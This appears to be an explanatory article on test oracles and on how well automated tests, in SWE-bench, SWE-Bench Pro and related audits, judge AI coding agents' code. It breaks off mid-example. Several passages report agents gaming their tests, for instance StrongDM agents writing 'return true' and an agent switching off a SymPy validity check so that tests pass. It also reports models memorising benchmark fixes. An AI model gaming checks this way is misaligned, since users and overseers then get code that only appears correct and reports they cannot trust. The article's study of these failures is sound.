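# Can automated tests make AI coding agents reliable for business software?

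## What is a test oracle, and why is one hard to build?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs to find out whether it behaves as it should. Programmers have automated much of this work, since a computer can run thousands of tests in the time a person needs for one. Judging whether each result is right is harder to automate. Computer scientists call the source of this judgement a test oracle, which may be a procedure, a document or a person.

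Oracles matter more now because of coding agents. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Companies want agents to write business software, such as programs that calculate prices and tax, route invoices for approval, and apply contract terms. If automated tests could reliably tell correct code from incorrect code, a company could use an agent's code without reading it. People who build and study coding agents disagree about whether tests can do that, and much of the disagreement is about oracles.

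### An input, a run and a check

An automated test is a small program that runs another program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. For example, an online shop might have the rule "10% off orders over £100". This is a business rule, a requirement that comes from how an organisation works and not from the technology. To test the shop's checkout code, a programmer could write a test that gives it a basket with one £120 item and checks that the total is £108. If the total is different, the test fails, and the programmer can usually see the expected and actual totals.

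Somebody read the rule, worked out the £108 by hand and typed it in. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes this as the traditional picture, in which the expected result is the oracle. Testers later extended the idea to include a reference program, which generates the expected results so that nobody has to type them.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is "a procedure that distinguishes between the correct and incorrect behaviors" of the system under test, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues. The survey traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the right outcome for a given input, so that a test can check for it. By the time of the survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically,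 with many successes, but those advances don't help with checking the outputs. For example, a program can generate a million shopping baskets overnight, but a test can check their totals only if someone knows what each basket should cost.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they relied on:

- a specification, meaning a statement of what the software must do, here in a form that a machine can check (317 publications);
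- an oracle derived from some other source, for instance an earlier version of the program, whose results the new version should reproduce (245);
- general signs of failure, such as a crash, which are nearly always wrong whatever the program is for (76);
- no automatic oracle at all, which leaves a human judge (56, largely on how to save that judge effort).

Most of these oracles are less useful for the shop's checkout than they seem. Code that charges £120 instead of £108 does not crash, so checking for crashes would miss the error. An earlier version helps only if it was right and the rule has not changed, and a new discount has no earlier version. A formal specification would work, but Barr and colleagues note that practitioners seldom write specifications, let alone formal ones. Developers do write documentation for other people, but it is often partial and ambiguous. So working programmers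 seldom have the kind of oracle that researchers studied most. Someone who knows the informal expectations and norms of the domain then has to judge the output, and that person's time is expensive.

### False accepts and false rejects

An oracle can make a mistake by passing incorrect code, which is a false accept, or by failing correct code, which is a false reject.

Barr and colleagues make this precise by comparing a real oracle, *D*, with a perfect oracle, *G*, which always gives the right answer. Nobody has a perfect oracle except in trivial cases. *D(a)* means that the real oracle accepts behaviour *a*, and *G(a)* means that *a* is right. The real oracle is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, so that everything it accepts is right. It is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, so that it accepts everything that is right. In general, an oracle cannot be both.

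*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), however, uses the technical terms nearly the other way round. It calls a specification "sound" if it does not reject valid programs and "complete" if it rejects incorrect ones. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this confusion.

The discount rule is enough to produce a false accept. Suppose the shop means that the whole order must come to more than £100. One version of the code adds up the basket and takes 10% off if the sum is over £100. Another version goes through the basket item by item and takes 10% off each item that costs more than £100. Both are natural readings of a short English sentence, and they give these totals:

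| Basket | Threshold applied to the order | Threshold applied to each item |
|---|---|---|
| One item at £120 | £108 | £108 |
| Two items at £60 | £108 | £120 |

Both versions pass the test with one £120 item, and for the item-by-item version that pass is a false accept. A second test, with two £60 items and an expected total of £108, catches the defect (a fault that makes the code behave incorrectly). The order comes to £120, so the customer should pay £108, but the item-by-item version charges the full £120 because neither item is over £100 on its own.

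That repair depended on somebody noticing the ambiguity and knowing which reading the shop intended. If the shop had meant single items over £100, the second test would fail the correct code and pass the incorrect code. Neither program shows which reading is right, and the sentence leaves other questions open too, such as whether the £100 includes VAT.

False rejects also happen when a check is stricter than the requirement. For example, a test might require the receipt to match "Total: £108.00" exactly. Code that prints "Total £108.00" would fail, even though the shop would accept it.

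Adding tests reduces the chance of false accepts but does not eliminate them. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a test suite as a finite set of inputs, each paired with an oracle. Far more programs pass every test than satisfy the specification, because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. With one test at £120, both versions of the checkout code pass.

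### How a coding agent uses test results

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works from the inside. Other agents follow much the same cycle:

1. The agent assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of the tools it can use.
2. A language model receives the prompt and returns either a final message for the user or a request for an action, such as running a command.
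3. If the model requested an action, the agent carries it out and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and can now react to what happened.
5. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message to the user in place of another request. That message ends the turn.

The agent gets test results at the third step. If it runs the checkout test and the output is "expected 108, got 120", the model can use the mismatch to aim its next edit at the cause. In the documentation for its agent Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to supply a check of this kind, because otherwise "looks done" is the only signal the agent has, and the user has to catch every mistake. The agent can run the check after doing the work, read the result and iterate until it passes. Anthropic describes having such a check as the difference between "a session you watch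 and one you walk away from". Users can also make the check binding with a script that runs it whenever the agent tries to finish and sends the agent back to work if the check fails, though Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight consecutive blocks.

The loop can correct only the errors that its oracle can detect. A failed test gives the agent an input, the expected result and the actual one, but a pass shows only that the two results matched, and the agent stops there. Suppose the shop's agent has only the £120 test and wrongly takes the rule to be about single items. It writes the item-by-item code, and the test passes, as it would for code based on the correct reading, so the agent reports success.

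Letting an agent stop once its tests pass also pushes its code towards the gaps in the oracle. Sion and April argue that the tests then work as a reward, which a capable optimiser can earn without doing what the user meant. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a crude form of this at the software company StrongDM, where agents passed narrowly written tests by using shortcuts such as `return true`, a line that reports success whatever the input. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes more generally that if an agent can run its checker during development, a passing score does not mean that it built what the user asked for.

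An agent can misread the discount rule through an honest mistake, without any such pressure. The problem gets worse if the agent also writes the tests, because it then uses the same misreading in both the code and the expected results, and the two agree even though both are wrong. Sion and April call this a modern instance of the oracle problem.

For most of the history of software, a human reader acted as another oracle alongside the tests and tended to miss different errors. A colleague who knows the shop might see that the code compares each item with £100 and ask whether that is right. If nobody reads the code, the decision to accept it depends entirely on whether the tests pass. Human review does seem to be getting less thorough. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Only 26% were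 very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Half said that the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and profits from the impression that human reviewers are overwhelmed, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

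### Can the checks replace the reader?

Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, presents two options. Either people read every line and check the logic by hand, which scales poorly when an agent produces thousands of lines a day, or they build tests so rigorous that nobody needs to read the code. Roy chooses the tests, as does McCarthy, whose rules for StrongDM's AI team include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". StrongDM compares source code to the numbers inside a trained AI model: "opaque weights whose correctness is inferred exclusively from externally observable behavior". On this view, it hardly matters who or what wrote the program if the checks are strong enough.

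That view depends heavily on what counts as "strong enough", and the people who hold it know this. Roy saw 38 unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) pass while a feature failed completely. McCarthy concluded that tests stored with the code were too easy for an agent to rewrite or satisfy trivially. His team moved to end-to-end user stories, often kept outside the code base, and now estimates what fraction of runs through those stories would probably satisfy a user.

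The computer scientist John Regehr wants tools that "take away the freedom to do the job badly". In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), he describes an AI-written compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler passed a test suite known to be hard but still had 34 serious translation bugs that were easy to find. Regehr argues that tools which generate test programs in bulk would have prevented these bugs if the agent had been able to use them while it worked.

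Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. Either answer fits the request, and a check can enforce either one, but somebody has to choose. In Lahiri's words, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A check is therefore limited by how well its writer understands what the business wants.

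Sion and April reach a similar conclusion by identifying four gaps between what a stakeholder wants and what a running system does. The requirement gap lies between what people want and what the specification states. The conformance gap lies between the specification and the program, and the evaluation gap lies between the specification and the tests the agent can see. The model gap lies between the assumed environment and the real one. Checking a program against its specification closes only the conformance gap. Hiding some checks from the agent addresses the evaluation gap. Checking alone cannot close the other two, because both concern whether people wrote down the right thing to check against. The shop's trouble over orders and items is a requirement gap.

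The two camps disagree less than it seems from their slogans. Roy says that the bottleneck is now knowing what to build and proving that it works, and Lahiri wants more automatic checking. They disagree about how much of a business's knowledge anyone can build into the checks before the software goes live, and what that would cost.

Regehr got his best result in a field where correctness is already defined in a form a machine can use. He gave Codex tools that measure whether certain small analysis routines inside compilers are valid and how precise they are. Codex then produced better routines than any he had seen in a real compiler. Mathematics determines what is correct for these routines, but only the shop can decide what is correct for the discount, and it may not have realized that it needed to decide.

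## How do coding benchmarks use tests to grade AI agents, and how good are those tests?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Reading thousands of solutions would take too long, so most coding benchmarks use automated tests to decide whether a solution is correct. A benchmark score is therefore the share of tasks on which a company would accept the agent's code if it relied only on the tests. The best-known benchmarks of this kind are SWE-bench and its two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 2026, OpenAI had engineers audit both successors task by task, and they found many tests in each that reject correct code.

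### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a project open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. A developer may then submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolves the issue and adds tests for the new behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had merged (accepted into its code) and that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

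Grading a task works like this:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the fix. It does not see the reference patch, which is the human-written change that originally resolved the issue, or the tests that came with it.
2. The agent edits the code. Its edits make up a patch, a proposed set of changes.
3. The grading program applies the patch to the repository and runs the hidden tests. Some of these failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. The others are regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix and check that the agent has not broken anything else.
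4. The task counts as solved only if every one of these tests passes.

There is no partial credit. The typical task has about 51 regression tests, but in 60% of tasks only one test checks the issue itself. When Jimenez and colleagues published the benchmark, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Developers wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests to confirm that their own solutions worked, but the benchmark uses them to judge solutions the developers had not considered.

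### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires an exactly worded warning that `copy` is unused and will be removed in a later version, so an agent that simply made the setting work would fail. The project's developers had agreed on that wording in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot see.

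OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task that scored 2 or more on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. From the rest, it selected 500, including as many tasks that took over an hour of work as it could and choosing the others at random.

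OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the old tests had been rejecting many correct solutions.

For the next year and a half, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as the standard measure of progress in coding. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, defended its quality but called it narrow. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

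### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

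| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Too-narrow tests, which insist on a detail of the code that the issue does not specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Too-wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue does not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flaws | 59.4% | 82 |

The hidden tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and one part of it, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue asking for these diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests begin by importing that function by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. If an agent writes the same logic but calls its function `read_type_hint`, the import fails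 before any diagrams are checked, and the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

In sympy-18199 the tests are too wide because they check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, with *n* = 5, *a* = 17 × 17 and *p* = 17, 0 is a solution because both 0⁵ and *a* leave a remainder of 0. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

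Both cases are false rejects. The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 had trouble with them, and a test that rejects correct code is one reason a model might have trouble. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. That is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362, and it is already well above Brand and Denain's estimate.

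Because the audit examined tasks that o3 failed, it was poor at finding tests that accept incorrect code, though it was good at finding tests that reject correct code. A task with lenient tests is easy to pass, so o3 would seldom fail it.

### Models that remember the answer

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from popular public projects, whose code AI companies use for training. Evidence now suggests the risk is greater than it looked in 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues found that most models scored about the same on tasks from before that year as on later ones.

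Contamination is a bigger problem when the tests require something the issue leaves out. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. An agent that knows only the issue and the code has little reason to choose that name. But GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` in a version "around 4.1 or 4.2", which it had evidently learned from Django's release notes.

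A test that wrongly rejects a correct fix from a model that hasn't seen the original can still pass a model that has memorized it. Two agents that are equally good at programming may therefore get different scores. Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI then searched for memorised answers directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini, given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, reproduced the exact pattern that the fix had introduced. These examples show that the models remember some tasks, but not how much their scores depend on that memory.

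Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that. They disguised the repositories of SWE-bench Verified without changing the programs' behaviour. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of functions within files and rewrote the code near each bug. The tested models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

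Disguising a task might lower scores by making the code harder to work with. To check this, Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks that were newer than the models. The agents needed more steps on these tasks, but their scores held up, so memory is the most likely reason for the drop on the older tasks. The experiment mostly used small, cheap models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, and the effect on the strongest models could be larger or smaller.

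Some evidence suggests that strong models remember more. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build 186 programs from specifications, then measured how many of the 12-token sequences (short pieces of code) in each agent's version also appeared in the public original. For Claude Fable 5, more than half of the sequences matched on 30 tasks, and 98% matched on one task. Eight other models never exceeded half on any task.

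Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark is flawed when its task descriptions contain the solution. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier manual check of SWE-bench found that for about a third of successful patches, the solution was already in the text of the issue or its comments. Brand and Denain do not count this as a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. Their point seems fair, though an agent that is given the solution has less to work out for itself.

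### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI had designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to address both contamination and unfair tests. Its 1,865 tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench. The average reference patch changes 107 lines in four files.

To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects whose licences make commercial training legally difficult, and bought private code from startups. To make the tests fairer, they had people write a list of requirements for each task. If the tests called a function by name, the agent also received that name, so an agent working on the pylint task would have known about `get_annotation`.

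GPT-5 solved 8.4% of the public tasks when given only a problem statement, and 25.9% when also given the requirements and names. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 8.2% to 22.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject valid alternatives. That is probably only part of the explanation, since a list of requirements also tells the agent what to build. Either way, about two thirds of the successes depended on someone having written down what the tests expected. A company that gives an agent a two-line request and an existing set of tests is closer to the condition in which the agents solved about 8% of tasks.

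OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise comes from running models at higher effort and with larger budgets. The 23.3% score matches a result Deng and colleagues got with GPT-5 at medium effort and a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the limit and 41.8% in their main runs. Still, most of the improvement was real progress on the benchmark, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too.

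An automatic filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these checked in two ways. AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. Unlike the 59.4% from February, both percentages are shares of the complete public set. They may still be too low, because both checks covered only the tasks the filter had flagged.

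The broken tasks have four kinds of flaw:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the prompt does not specify, as in pylint-4551.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer, as in sympy-18199.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

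Low-coverage tests let incorrect solutions pass, while the other flaws mainly cause tests to reject correct ones. The engineers saw low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent pipeline. The two methods disagreed more about this flaw than about any other.

The top score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given the audit. A model with that score fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, so if 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of those passes, going by the engineers' labels. That leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed despite a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading prompt. It may have inferred what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have memorised the original fix. OpenAI's earlier search for memorised answers also found some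 in SWE-Bench Pro, though they were rarer and less complete than in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months. It traces the benchmark's flaws to how open-source projects work. Developers and contributors often discuss a change at length before accepting it, and the tests they write are meant to check that particular change. Much of what the tests require was settled in those discussions and never written in the issue. The same problem arises in business software if colleagues agree on the details of a rule in a meeting but put only the outline in the written request.

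### Are the scores still good for ranking models?

One defence of these benchmarks is that every model faces the same flawed tests. If a broken test lowers all scores equally, the better model still comes out ahead. The results of Deng and colleagues give this some support, since they tested six model configurations on both public code and the startups' private code:

| Model | Public tasks solved ($2 limit) | Private tasks solved |
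|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 12 rank in the same order on both sets. The other three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, have fairly similar scores. A public benchmark can therefore distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but a lead of a few points is little evidence that one model is better.

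Close comparisons are also unreliable because the conditions are not equal. Some models remember more of the public code than others, and the software around the model also affects scores. Brand and Denain note that Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom set-up. A ranking helps a company choose an agent, but to decide whether it can stop reading the agent's code, the company needs to know how often code that passes the tests is correct.

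The leading laboratories have largely moved their headline claims to newer benchmarks. The main charts in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement include Terminal-Bench 4.0 and no version of SWE-bench. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the scores that Anthropic published in November. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a patch is good enough to merge, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. On FrontierSWE v2, they scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2% respectively. Both benchmarks rank the three models in the same order, which again supports the defence of rankings. But on FrontierCode, Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the gap between them does not come from the models alone. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) also cites FrontierCode 2.0 for OpenAI's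 newest models.

### Should every score come with an audit trail?

New benchmarks may have flaws that nobody has found yet. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for all of them. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also report a separate score for that part.

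Laboratories already do a little of this. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about memorisation to its SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7, screening three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaving the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores (*SWE Atlas*, 2026). But companies also advertise results on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't examine. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE without disclosing the benchmark's contents or how it was vetted. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to internal benchmarks too.

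An audit trail for SWE-bench Verified would let a buyer compare a model's score on all 500 tasks with its score on the 418 in which the audit found no flaw. Only OpenAI can currently make that comparison. It released its reviewers' ratings in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that for the two 2026 audits it published the findings without the labels for each task.

A public list of everything that the hidden tests require, however, could end up in the training data of the next models, which would then pass because they had seen the list. Deng and colleagues kept 858 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro private so that they could later check for such overfitting. A large gap between a model's public and private scores would suggest overfitting, and it could be reported without revealing the private tests. But buyers would have to trust that whoever holds those tests had checked them properly.

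## How often is code that passes the tests still wrong?

Researchers in automated program repair were asking this question before language models could write useful code. Their tools fixed bugs largely by trial and error. A tool such as GenProg made many small changes to a faulty program, ran the tests on each version and kept one that passed. The result was often an overfitting patch. Martinez and Franch (2026) define this in *What's in a Benchmark?* as a patch that passes every available test, including the one that reveals the bug, but is still incorrect because the tests check too little.

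*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding that patches can pass the tests and still be wrong to two studies from 2015. Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier tools had counted as successes. Some failed the tests they had supposedly passed, because the grading scripts checked the output too loosely, and others passed but broke something else. Smith and colleagues found that patches written by beginner programmers also overfit the tests. Long and Rinard later found that, among the changes two repair tools could make, incorrect ones that pass the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

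Coding agents write much better patches than those tools did, but SWE-bench also accepts a patch if it passes the tests. Martinez and Franch point out that software engineering researchers typically report how many of their passing patches are correct, while AI researchers usually report only how many pass.

### Early estimates for SWE-bench

OpenAI's audits were better at finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept incorrect code. To find the second kind, researchers have to start with patches that passed. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 passing patches written by GPT-4. Three of the researchers compared each one with the reference patch. They judged 32 patches (12.75%) incorrect and another 37 (14.74%) incomplete, for example because they left out an edge case that the reference patch handled.

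The share of passing patches that were incorrect was about the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 14 of 112. This makes sense because OpenAI had screened those tasks for tests that reject valid solutions, and that screening would miss most tests that check too little.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developer changed. When they ran all of the project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. A company can avoid accepting patches like these by running its whole test suite.

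They then used a language model to write tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently, and succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

In one of their examples, a user had reported that the mathematics library SymPy failed to create an ordinary point in a certain mode, giving an error that its coordinates were imaginary. The agent removed the error by switching off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The benchmark's tests passed, but SymPy would now also accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary.

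If 22 in 77 is typical of all 260 patches, about 74 are incorrect. The project's other tests caught 23 more that the comparison had missed, bringing the total to about 11% of the 877. If all the undecided patches were incorrect too, the same calculation would give 31%. Most of the difference between 11% and 31% comes from cases where three researchers couldn't tell what the program was supposed to do, even with the issue, the code and the reference patch.

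### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

Reading patches by hand is slow, and every new agent produces new patches to read. Better tests can be reused. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, therefore built a system that adds tests to a benchmark. It draws on mutation testing, an old technique in which programmers put deliberate faults into a program to see whether its tests notice. The system handles each task as follows:

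1. A language model (GPT-5 in the main experiment) reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, then writes more tests.
2. The model looks for tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A separate program finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests never run some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.
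4. The model writes up to two incorrect patches that look plausible and pass the original tests.
5. Three model judgements, by majority vote, decide whether each of these patches is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch.
6. If an incorrect patch still passes, the model adds a test that rejects it. If a patch fails although it behaves just like the reference patch, the model loosens the test responsible.

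One task is to make Astropy, an astronomy library, ignore case when it reads "NO", which marks a missing value in some data files. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it. A model wrote a patch that recognises only "NO" and "no". This patch passed the original tests because they contain only those two spellings, but it would fail a test that includes "No".

The deliberately incorrect patches were more useful than the search for unexecuted code. The tests from the first two steps rejected at least one agent's patch on 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at the incorrect patches raised it to 251. Companies often measure their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a line without checking what the line did. High coverage is therefore weak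 evidence that the tests would catch a mistake.

### What the stronger tests rejected

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. All had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the revised tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

The researchers also tried the method on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes the drop look somewhat larger. Still, SWE-Bench Pro does not seem to have better tests, even though its tasks are harder.

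To see what kinds of mistakes the new tests caught, two of the researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by hand:

| Type of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Logic error | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary case, such as an empty input | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

One of the logic errors involves a permission rule similar to those in business software. Django's administration site has a "Save as new" button, which copies a record. Django showed the button to users who were allowed to change records. But copying creates a record, so according to the issue, the button should depend on permission to add records instead. The agent's code required both permissions. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them, so they missed the mistake.

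This manual check is good evidence about the types of error but weaker evidence that the rejections were fair, because it had no category for patches that were actually correct. At least one of the paper's examples is debatable. Another Django issue asks for a new way of passing a database password to a separate program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches do not. Those patches fail the revised tests, which supply a number as the password. This is a defect only if Django promises to accept numeric passwords, and the reference patch alone is not enough to show that it does.

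### Errors in the new tests

Stronger tests can also reject correct code. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that depended on details of the reference patch. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The developer fixed the crash with a function that shortens the displayed text, and chose a limit of 42 characters. The function's default limit is 240, and neither limit appears in the issue, but one of the new tests required the text to be no longer than 42 characters. A patch that stopped the crash but kept the default limit would have failed.

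The researchers revised or removed the faulty tests before they counted the 2,184 rejections. They also published a lower figure, 1,683 rejections or 15.2%, which leaves out all new tests for those 53 tasks. So even after the repairs, about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. The repaired tests still rejected at least one patch on 45 of the 53 tasks, compared with 206 of the other 447. They may just be more thorough, but some may still be too strict, so the lower figure is safer to use.

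Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not patches. Measuring how often the new tests reject correct patches would require patches already known to be correct.

### A function that the tests never reach

Many false accepts happen because a change in one place affects code somewhere else. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, describe a clear case, the task django-11276. It involves two functions:

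- `escape` prepares text for a web page by replacing characters that have a special meaning there with codes. It used to turn an apostrophe into `&#39;`.
- `urlize` finds web addresses in a text and turns them into links. The text it receives may already contain codes, so it first converts them back into ordinary characters.

The issue asked Django's developers to make `escape` use a function from Python's standard library. That function writes an apostrophe as `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`, and browsers display both the same way. But `urlize` recognised only `&#39;`, so the developer updated both functions.

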